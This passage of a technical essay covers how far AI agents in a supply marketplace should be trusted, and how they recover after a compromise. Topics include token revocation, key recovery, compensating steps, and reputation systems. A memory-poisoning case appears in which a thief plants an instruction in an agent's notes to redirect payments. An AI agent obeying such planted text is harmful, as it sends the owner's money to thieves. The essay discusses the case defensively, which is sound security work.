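Parakhin simulated the methods in several scenarios, measuring time in abstract steps called ticks. In one, a single agent updated customer records at 100 requests per tick. In another, a payment agent had delegated work down a three-level chain, and each agent acted in about half the ticks.

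| Method | Unauthorised requests, one fast agent | Unauthorised requests, three-level chain |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 500 | 14.9 |
| Periodic check | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Request limit | 50 | 32.3 |

The main result, a 120-fold difference between expiry and the request limit for the fast agent, follows directly from the settings, which gave the token either a life of 60 ticks or a limit of 50 requests. A token that lasted half a tick would also have allowed 50 requests and needed renewal just as often. The two limits are therefore interchangeable when the agent's speed is steady. The request limit is better when an agent might suddenly speed up, as a hijacked agent may well do.

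A request limit alone has the opposite weakness, because a thief who makes one request a day can use a 50-request token for seven weeks. It is safer to set both limits, as SAGA's tokens do. The thief then gets at most

min(n, v × lifetime)

requests. The cost is the extra renewals. With a limit of 50, one request in 50 needs a trip to the issuer, or 2%, and with a limit of ten it is 10%.

In the chain, immediate notice worked best. The request limit, which applied to each agent separately, lost its advantage, and its results varied most from run to run. Expiry did well partly by luck, because the tokens lasted 120 ticks and had only 20 left when the revocation came at tick 100. At the same rate of about 1.5 requests per tick, a revocation just after the tokens were issued would have allowed about 180 requests.

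These simulations had at most ten agents and no real network. Parakhin also points out that a limit on the number of requests doesn't limit their effect, since a thief can choose the 50 most damaging ones.

### Tokens made from other tokens

If B used its token to obtain a narrower one for X, the haulier's agent, cancelling B's token may or may not cancel X's. *ResidualAuth* (2026) contrasts two widely used systems. The token-exchange standard for OAuth, the usual framework for granting access on the web, doesn't require any lasting link between the old and new tokens. Vault, a system for storing credentials, normally revokes a token's children along with it, but also allows orphan tokens, which have no parent.

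The problem is worst with offline tokens, which a service can check from the signatures alone. They are quick to use because the service doesn't have to contact the issuer, but for the same reason it may never receive notice that the issuer has cancelled one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". It recommends request limits as a safeguard and a standard for sending security alerts between organisations in near real time.

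Another option is to check every token online. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that the extra delay is acceptable in most cases. But if A wants to be able to cut off any branch of a chain separately, the delay depends on the chain's depth.

Short-lived tokens avoid the check. The same paper considers a lifetime of about five minutes. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, recommends tokens that last under an hour over a revocation system, and limits those for temporary helpers to a few minutes. At one request per second, a thief could make 300 requests in five minutes and 3,600 in an hour. At 100 per second, the thief could make 30,000 and 360,000, so a lifetime that suits a human user may be far too long for an agent.

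A delegation chain can also fail closed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent that has delegated authority must regularly prove that it is still live. If the proofs stop, the credentials below it in the chain stop working within a known time. This limits how long a forgotten subagent can keep acting, but an attacker who controls the parent agent may be able to keep sending the proofs.

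A may also want to act before it is sure. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats restriction and revocation as separate decisions, so a security alert about B could limit what X may do while B's and X's credentials are still valid. For example, A could let X read delivery addresses but not change them until someone has investigated the alert.

Revocation is least disruptive when each session has its own token. If agent A gives supplier B a separate token for each order, A can cancel the token for the second order without affecting the first. If B's token covers both orders, A has to interrupt both, and if one token works for every supplier, C and D lose access too. But if a thief controls B's computer, A has to find and cancel every token B holds, which is easier if A has recorded which tokens belong to B.

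### Work that is already under way

Revoking a stolen token may not stop work that the thief has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation in both MCP and A2A is a request to stop, so a successful reply doesn't prove that the work has ended.

Suppose X works for both B and C. The thief uses B's authority to make X reserve 100 kilos of flour and queue a purchase order. A then cancels the task, revokes B's token and confirms that the program that started the task has exited. All three steps succeed, but the order is still in the queue, and X later buys the flour.

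A could shut X down, but this would also stop its legitimate work for C. If A leaves X running without changing anything, X might complete the thief's purchase under C's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore propose a protocol that shuts down one source of authority at a time:

1. The issuer records a cut-off, after which it grants nothing new under the cancelled authority.
2. Each service that can carry out an action puts up a *fence*, a check at the last moment before the action takes effect. The fence rejects anything that depends on the cancelled authority.
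3. Each service lists what it accepted before its fence went up and which messages it sent to other services. The lists have to match, because a message in transit doesn't appear in either service's queue.
4. Work may continue only if another grant is sufficient by itself, and the system records the switch to that grant.

The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate, however long A waits.

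In a small set of tests without real service providers, a delayed action went through when the system only cancelled the task, and also when it made the cut-off but had no fences. With both the cut-off and fences, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. But the protocol needs every service involved to cooperate. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they can't certify a service that offers no way to query it, block it or confirm that its work has ended. This could include many A2A agents, since the standard lets them hide their internal workings.

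### Making the channel safe again

If the thief copied B's encryption keys as well as its token, A and B need new keys. With *forward secrecy*, a thief who steals today's keys still can't read messages from earlier sessions. *Post-compromise security*, which cryptographers first defined formally in 2016, means that A and B can lock the thief out again, provided they exchange a few messages without interference.

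Cremers, Jacomme and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of Session-Handling in Secure Messaging* (2023), explain how the messaging app Signal achieves the second property. A picks a new secret a and sends the public value gᵃ, while B picks b and sends gᵇ. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ, which they mix into the old key:

new key = KDF(old key, gᵃᵇ).

A KDF is a one-way function that produces keys. A thief who has the old key and sees both public values still can't compute gᵃᵇ, so the new key is secret. But a thief who substitutes another value during the exchange could keep their access.

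Session scope suits forward secrecy because each session uses fresh keys, so a stolen session key exposes only that session. Post-compromise security usually requires the parties to keep something from one session to the next. If every session starts afresh from B's long-term key, anyone who steals that key can impersonate B in a new session. If the next session also depends on a secret that A and B updated in the last one, the thief's copy of the old secret is no longer enough.

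### One agent in five groups

*The Complexities of Healing in Secure Group Messaging* (Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok, 2021) examines what happens when the victim belongs to several groups, whereas earlier analyses had looked at one group at a time. The paper compares two designs. In one, each pair of members shares a key, and the sender sends each group message separately to every other member. In the other, each group has its own key, which all its members share.

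Suppose A belongs to five groups: one with B, one with C, one with D, one with B and C, and one with all three suppliers. A thief copies everything on A's computer and then stays quiet for a while. A needs to do the following:

| Goal | If keys belong to pairs | If keys belong to groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the thief reading any of the five groups | Send one message to the largest group | Send an update in each of the five groups |
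| Stop the thief posing as A to B, C or D in a new group | Nothing more | Replace A's signing key as well |

With pairwise keys, the message to the largest group refreshes A's keys with B, C and D, and all five groups use those same keys. With group keys, the message repairs only the largest group, so the thief can still read the other four. Even after an update in each of the five groups, the thief can use A's stolen signing key to open a sixth group and pose as A there. Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok conclude that the group-key designs they studied, including a draft of the MLS standard for group messaging, never fully recover if an attacker can create new users.

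With pairwise keys, each message in a group of 1,000 takes 999 separate encryptions, while group-key designs arrange members in a tree, so an update involves only about ten levels. Pairwise keys also don't help with parties outside the updated group, so the thief could still pose as A to a supplier that A has never dealt with.

The proposed remedy keeps the group keys but gives A a signing key that it updates regularly for all its current and future groups. A should replace this key before it replaces the group keys. Otherwise, the thief could sign another update in A's name and get back into a group that A has just repaired.

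The result runs against the usual argument for narrow scope. Separate keys for each group limit the damage if only one leaks, but A has more to repair if a thief takes them all. The final MLS standard from the IETF, the internet standards body, leans towards separate keys. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* recommends a different signing key for each group and regular updates in all of them. An agent with 500 open orders would need software to do this automatically.

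Signal's pairwise keys had a different weakness. When Cremers, Jacomme and Naska copied the contents of a phone running the May 2022 version, they found two situations in which the copy could return to a conversation after the owner's keys had recovered, using only the app's ordinary interface. A Signal conversation can contain several sessions, and the app kept up to 40 of them in case messages arrived late. Any old session that could decrypt an incoming message became the active one again. The proof of recovery was correct for each session but did not cover the whole conversation, which is what mattered to the user. The researchers proposed changing how the app handles sessions and proved in a formal model that this restores the guarantee.

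### Who vouches for the new key

The remedy also depends on which key the thief took and how. The IETF document distinguishes a thief who could use A's signing key for a while from one who copied it. If the key was inside a secure chip, A can regain control by sending its own update once the thief has lost access to the computer. If the thief has a copy, A needs a new credential, and everyone else has to stop accepting the old one. A thief who is still active can keep updating keys in A's place, in which case the other members have to remove A from the group.

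B can't sign its replacement key with the stolen one, because the thief could sign a false replacement the same way. Somebody else has to confirm the change, such as the registry or a person at B whom A's owner telephones. So each repair relies on trust of a wider scope than the trust that failed. B's long-term key can secure a new session, and the registry can certify a new long-term key. If the registry fails, the repair has to come from outside the protocol, as it did when browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities.

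### Undoing what the thief did

New keys don't return money or cancel orders. Database researchers met a related problem with tasks that take hours or days. A database can normally undo an unfinished task completely, but only by keeping everyone else away from the data until the task ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long task into short steps and giving each a *compensating* step. If the task can't finish, the system runs the compensating steps for the work already done. For a task that fails after its second step, the sequence is

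T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁,

where T is a step and C compensates for it.

| Step in a flour order | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve 100 kilos from B | Release the flour | B may have turned away another buyer |
| Book X to deliver it | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Pay B a deposit | Ask for a refund | A loss, if B can't or won't pay |
| Send B a confidential recipe | None | B knows the recipe |

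If the deposit fails, A cancels X and then releases the flour. This compensation repairs the consequences as far as possible, but it is not a true undo, because others could see and act on each step as soon as it was complete.

A compromise is harder to repair than an ordinary failure. A saga compensates for a task that stops halfway, but a thief's order may have finished without errors. So A has to keep its compensating steps after the order is complete, and some of them will expire. On Friday A can release the reserved flour, but by Monday the flour may be on its way, and A can only send it back.

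A also needs authority to carry out the repair. If A revokes B's token before B has used it to process the refund, A blocks its own repair. One solution is a separate token that permits refunds and cancellations but not orders. A should also stop any work in progress before starting the repair, or a queued purchase may go through just after A has released the flour.

An LLM agent could work out compensating steps as it goes, which would help in cases the designer didn't foresee. But the model may still have the thief's text in its context, so it is a poor choice for planning the repair. It would be safer to store a compensating step outside the model whenever the agent acts, and to have a person approve any steps the agent improvises.

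Some acts have no compensating step. A can't make a competitor forget a price, and a refund can't remove contaminated flour from bread a bakery has already baked. Blockchain payments are an important case for agents. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) notes that nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without breaking the assumptions the system rests on. The recipient could send the money back, but a thief is unlikely to. Agents should leave such acts until the end of a task, after every check that might stop it, and hold large ones for human approval.

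Limiting trust to a session narrows what A has to review after a compromise. If the thief had only the token for B's second order, A has to review only the steps logged in that session, provided the log was stored where the thief couldn't edit it. A limit on each counterparty's total caps the losses that A can't recover.

### Cleaning an agent's memory

Replacing keys doesn't remove what an agent has already read. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after its credential is revoked. Hostile instructions can persist in the same way. Suppose the thief used B's second session to plant a sentence in A's memory telling A to send all future payments to a new account. Even after canceling the token, replacing every key and recovering the money, A could follow that instruction and pay the thief again the next day.

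Closing the session may not help, because the sentence may be in notes that A reads in later sessions. The experiments described earlier mainly concern how false memories get in and what they do, so there is less evidence on how to remove them.

Deleting the hostile note is only the start, because A may have written other notes under its influence. Suppose B's session 3 plants the sentence and the following sessions go like this:

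| Session | Earlier notes that A read | Is the new note suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with B | None | Yes, it contains the hostile sentence |
| 4, with C | Session 3 | Yes |
| 5, with D | None | No |
| 6, with C | Session 4 | Yes |

If A recorded which notes it read in each session, it can delete the notes from sessions 3, 4 and 6 and keep the one from session 5. The note from session 6 is suspect even though A never read the original sentence in that session. Without such records, A has to restore its memory from after session 2 and lose everything since. An investigator could try to trace the influence from the logs, but the best methods described earlier found the exact source of a natural failure in only about half the cases.

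A could also restore the old memory and rebuild the rest from its records, leaving out B's hostile message. This would recover some of what A learned, but the record of session 4 includes A's own replies to C, which the message may have shaped. It is safest for A to rebuild from facts it can confirm elsewhere, such as deliveries and bank payments.

A has to remove the sentence everywhere it was stored, including summaries, search indexes and backups. A restored backup may also contain old tokens, so A should check its permissions before it resumes work. If A passed the sentence to C's agent, C has to remove its copies too.

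This is perhaps the strongest argument for keeping a separate memory for each counterparty. If A had read B's text only in sessions with B, it could erase B's notes and leave the rest alone.

None of this proves that the memory is clean. A can test the agent with sample orders to see whether it tries to pay the wrong account, but a hidden instruction may apply only to orders above a certain size or after a certain date. Deleting too much usually does less harm than missing such an instruction.

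### Deciding whether to deal with B again

A compromise shows that B's security failed once, and A needs some reason to think it won't fail in the same way again. The compromise doesn't show that B is dishonest, since B may be the victim.

The most useful evidence is about how the thief got in. If the thief used a stolen password, B could show that it now requires a second proof of identity. If B doesn't know how the thief got in, the thief may be able to steal the new keys too. A should also ask whether B has revoked its old credentials and restored its agent's memory from a copy saved before the theft. A can test whether the old token still works, but it has to take B's word for the state of the memory unless an outside auditor has examined it.

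How B behaved after the discovery also matters. A supplier that warned its customers within hours has given them more reason to trust it than DigiNotar gave by staying silent. It may even be safer to rely on than D, whose security nobody has tested.

A run of good sessions is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each session with B has the same independent chance p of going wrong. If n sessions in a row go well, A can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which

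(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

After 20 good sessions, the failure rate p could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 100 good sessions to bring that upper bound below 3%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%. These figures assume that failures happen at random, but a thief who still controls B can handle 300 small orders correctly and cheat on the next large one. The record is also less relevant if B replaced its model as part of the repair, because A's earlier experience was with a different agent.

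A can limit how much it risks by readmitting B in stages. It might start with read access and a 50-euro limit on unpaid deliveries, and raise the limit only as B provides evidence about the cause. This protects A even if the evidence is wrong, as long as B can't earn a limit so high that it could gain more from one large theft than it gave up by behaving well.

Readmitting B works differently at each scope. If A judges every session on its own and keeps no records, B returns on the same terms as a stranger. If trust attaches to the counterparty, A can be strict while C, which sells only cheap goods to B, accepts it back at once. In a marketplace with one registry, a single decision restores B's access to every buyer. B doesn't have to convince 200 buyers separately, but if the registry is wrong, all 200 are exposed again. A registry could instead restore B's listing with a note of the date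 and cause of the compromise, and let each buyer set its own limit.

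## How the scope of trust affects cooperation over repeated dealings

A supplier also has a reason to deliver well if it expects the buyer to remember a bad delivery. This is the strongest argument against always limiting trust to a single session, because an agent that forgets its partners can't penalize them later for performing badly.

### When honesty pays

Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose A pays for flour at the same moment as B ships it, so each has to choose before seeing what the other does. A can cheat with a payment that will bounce, and B can cheat by shipping spoiled flour. Their profits are:

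| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cheats | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever A does, B earns more by cheating: 5 instead of 3 if A is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if A cheats. The same is true for A. In a single deal, both therefore cheat and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were honest.

Repeated deals can change this. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit from the next deal. It is below 1 because B would rather have the profit now and because the next deal may never happen. Suppose A is honest until B cheats and then cheats B in every later deal. If B stays honest, its profits are worth

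3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

If B cheats now, it gets 5 once and 1 in each later deal, which is worth

5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Honesty pays at least as well if 3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If B cheats, it gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later deal with A. It stays honest if those later deals are together worth at least one deal today.

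### How much the agents remember

If each session is a single deal and neither agent keeps a record of it, neither can lose future business by cheating. Each session is then a one-off game, so both cheat, however much they value the future.

Now suppose there are 11 agents. Each agent's next partner is equally likely to be any of the other ten, and δ is 0.9 from one of its deals to the next. Each agent remembers only its own partners and punishes only those that cheated it. If B cheats A, it loses honest business with A alone, and it has a 0.1 chance of meeting A in any given deal. The next meeting may come one deal later, two deals later or more, so the discount factor between meetings is

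(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9²) + … = 0.09 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.47.

This factor is just below 0.5, so B does better by cheating. With a reliable public record, all ten partners would learn that B had cheated and would punish it. Cheating would then affect every later deal, so the factor would be 0.9 again.

| What the agents remember | Discount factor that matters | B's gain from cheating once | B's later loss, at today's value |
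|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Their own partners | 0.47 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Everyone's conduct | 0.9 | 2 | 18 |

The record has to show whether an agent cheated an honest partner or punished a cheater. Otherwise, agents that punish cheaters would soon have bad records themselves.

### Long sessions and few partners

Memory of one's own partners narrowly fails to sustain cooperation here, but it would succeed with a discount factor of 0.91. It would also succeed at 0.9 if each agent had nine partners or fewer, because B's later deals are worth nine of today's deals in total and A's share would then be at least one. With 50 partners, δ would have to be about 0.98. A buyer that deals with a few regular suppliers may therefore not need a public record.

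Memory that lasts for only one session can be enough to sustain cooperation if A and B make many deliveries in that session, because each can punish the other for cheating before it ends. But they must not know in advance which delivery is the last. If both know that it is the 20th, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Since both will cheat in the 20th, they have no reason to be honest in the 19th, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. A deposit that A holds until the session ends could prevent this.

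### Enforcement by a whole community

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. So in the flour example, a record of whether B is in good standing would be enough, without B's whole history.

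Kandori also showed that communities can sometimes sustain cooperation without labels. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains how this works through a *contagion strategy*. An agent that meets a cheat starts cheating everyone, its victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the original offender. This can work even if the agents never know whom they are dealing with. In the 11-agent example, then, relying on memory of one's own partners fails only when agents punish the offender alone.

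Contagion is a poor basis for a market, however, because most of its victims are innocent and a single mistake can end cooperation for everyone. An agent that has just been cheated may also prefer to stay honest, to slow the spread of cheating. Kandori's proof avoids this by assuming that an agent loses a lot by being honest with a cheat. Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows. In the flour example it is only 1, because an agent facing a cheat earns 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating.

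Ellison solved part of this problem in 1994 by adding amnesties. After each round, a public random signal may cancel all punishments, which lets agents that are patient enough cooperate whatever the exact payoffs. Amnesties work for rare, independent mistakes but less well against agents that always cheat, because an honest agent that suspects there are many of them may have no reason to resume cooperation afterward.

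A market of software agents will probably contain a few that never cooperate, if only because attackers have compromised them. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that if any agent may be of this type, and agents seldom meet the same partner twice, they can't sustain cooperation just by remembering their own past partners. They can sustain it if partners exchange messages when they meet, even though nobody can verify the messages.

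In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, without such communication, recognisable identities don't help much in a large group. For their result not to apply, 1 − δ has to shrink at least as fast as 1 ÷ √N as the group size N grows, so a group 100 times larger needs 1 − δ to be roughly ten times smaller. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but the members give up some profitable trade.

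### The price newcomers pay

A bad record deters B only if B can't escape it, but B's owner may come back under a new name. If everyone trusts newcomers, B can cheat under a new name each time and earn 5 per deal instead of 3.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe the usual solution as paying one's dues. Newcomers have to accept bad treatment from established members for a while, which puts anyone who takes a new name at a disadvantage. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and playing-card traders without a reputation had to send their cards first when trading with someone who had one.

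In the flour example, B gains 2 by cheating and pays its dues in the next deal. The dues must therefore be at least 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2, which is nearly three-quarters of the profit from an honest deal. Every honest newcomer must pay them too.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large market with free name changes and occasional mistakes. In their model, if a share α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the dues cost

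α ÷ (2 − α)

of the gains from cooperation. At 10% turnover this is about 5%, and at 25% it is about 14%. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats, and then trusting nobody, would avoid the dues, but one slip would end all cooperation.

The result also bears on small trial orders, which limit a newcomer's trade until it has proved itself. These are less efficient than a discount, because what the newcomer loses in a discount goes to its partner, while a small order loses profit that both sides could have made. But a discount doesn't protect A if the newcomer is incompetent or compromised, so small orders may still be worth the lost profit.

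An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poorer honest members. The other option is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's identity and then signs a new key without seeing it, so it knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. For software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, not the agent.

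### Members that vouch for one another

Dishonest members can also improve their records by praising one another. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tried to prevent this in file-sharing networks by giving more weight to ratings from trusted members. Each member i subtracts its bad downloads from j from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then scales its ratings so that they add up to 1. If c_ij is the scaled rating, member j's score is

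t_j = (1 − a)(c_1j t_1 + … + c_nj t_n) + a p_j.

The last term reserves a share, a, of all trust for a few members chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. Each score depends on the others, so the algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates until the scores settle. In a test with 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

In a simulation where 40% of members sent only fake files and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. EigenTrust relied on a few members chosen in advance. Without them, the colluders' scores would have risen sharply, so everyone has to assume that none of those members is a colluder.

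The colluders spread more fakes when they divided the work. Some uploaded only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners that uploaded only fakes. With 500 good uploads, a group could spread about 5,000 fakes this way, compared with about 2,500 when each colluder uploaded both good files and fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust resists three kinds of coalition but performs poorly against one that combines two types of malicious member.

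New names also remain a problem. EigenTrust sends 10% of requests to members with no score so that they can build one, but an attacker could fill that group with false names. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, but in a market of software agents this would exclude legitimate members too.

### A public registry in use

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give agents a shared public record. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and lets anyone register an agent or rate one. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its identity and feedback records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

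| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

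Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source. This suggests the accounts are related but doesn't prove it, since one platform may fund accounts for many unrelated users. In a separate check, they found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents there normally use, which is harder to explain.

The ratings are also hard to compare because some reviewers score from 0 to 5, others score from 0 to 100 under the same heading, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. A simple average of them has no clear meaning.

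A record deters B only if it gets worse when B cheats and stays good when B doesn't. There is little reason to expect either from ERC-8004's feedback as it stood in May. The registry's designers intended it only as a foundation. They warn against averaging all the ratings and expect other services to filter them, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for judging reviewers did not yet exist. A could count only ratings from reviewers it already trusts, but then it would have to do much of the work that a public record should save.

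Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task, and that the registry limit each reviewer's influence and use a median instead of an average. These changes would help, but a colluder could still pay its own agent and then praise it. Xiong and colleagues also suggest making influence more expensive as the value at stake rises.

### Broad memory with narrow authority

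The reasons for keeping a broad record of B's conduct don't justify giving B broad access. A can consult a record of B's dealings with every buyer and then issue a token for only one order. The table below combines the 11-agent example with the earlier one in which a thief steals a single token and A has six open sessions.

| Memory of conduct | Authority of each token | Does honesty pay? | Sessions open to the thief |
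|---|---|---|---|
| None | One session | No | 1 |
| None | Whole protocol | No | 6 |
| Reliable public record | One session | Yes | 1 |
| Reliable public record | Whole protocol | Yes | 6 |

Agents have more reason to be honest when their conduct is remembered in later dealings, and limiting their authority limits the harm they can do if they cheat anyway. A designer can do both by combining a public record of conduct with tokens that are valid for only one session.

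Each also makes up for a weakness in the other. The earlier cap on unpaid deliveries limits how much a cheat can take in repeated small amounts, but it doesn't make honesty more profitable relative to cheating. Halving every order halves all four profits, so the threshold for δ stays at 0.5.

Memory can't deter B from cheating on one unusually large order. If an order is k times the normal size, B gains 2k by cheating and loses 18 later, so cheating pays once k is above nine. A limit on the size of each order keeps the gain from cheating below the later loss. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in EigenTrust, which doesn't stop a member that sends one virus in every 100 files.

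Like shared memory, a shared record should hold only structured facts, such as "delivered" or "unpaid". ERC-8004 lets reviewers write their own labels, so a designer who uses it would have to filter those labels.

### A false accusation

Suppose D, a rival supplier, falsely reports that B took its money and delivered nothing. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that classic models of community enforcement, including Kandori's, leave out such errors.

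If everyone believes a false report that B cheated and punishes B permanently, B earns 1 instead of 3 in every later deal, a loss worth 18 today. If only A wrongly concluded that B cheated and punished it, the loss would be 1.8. A public record therefore makes B's loss from a false accusation ten times as large, just as it does for the loss from actual cheating.

A more forgiving rule would reduce the harm. Friedman and Resnick show that a single round of punishment can be enough to deter cheating when members can't change their names. B has to stay honest in its next deal while its partner cheats, so it earns 0 instead of 3, a loss worth 2.7 today. This still exceeds the 2 that B could gain by cheating on a normal order. But cheating would be profitable on any order more than 1.35 times the normal size, compared with nine times under permanent punishment. If A wants to forgive quickly, it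 has to set a tighter limit on the size of each order.

Narrow authority reduces the damage. D's report gives D no access to A's systems. If A uses the record only to decide whether to open new sessions, B's existing orders can continue within their limits. If the marketplace instead cancelled B's tokens automatically after a bad report, D could stop all of B's orders with one message.

The method of calculating scores matters just as much. The most-rated agent in ERC-8004 had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more rating, of about −155,000, would bring that average down to zero. Submitting a rating on Base costs a median of $0.0027. The agent could reply to the rating, but this wouldn't change its average.

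EigenTrust is much harder to abuse in this way. It replaces negative totals with zero, so D can withhold its own trust from B but can't cancel trust from others. This also suits a market where new names are easy to get, because a cheat can drop a bad record by changing its name, while an honest supplier would lose years of good history by doing the same. But a buyer can't tell a supplier that has cheated it from one it has never met.

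Requiring evidence would stop accusers that have never dealt with B. D would have to produce an order signed by B and proof that it paid. This requirement wouldn't stop a real customer from lying about a delivery unless B had obtained a signed receipt. Until someone settles the dispute, A can give more weight to its own experience of two years of good deliveries from B, as EigenTrust allows. C has never bought from B and has only the public record, so it might start with a small order.
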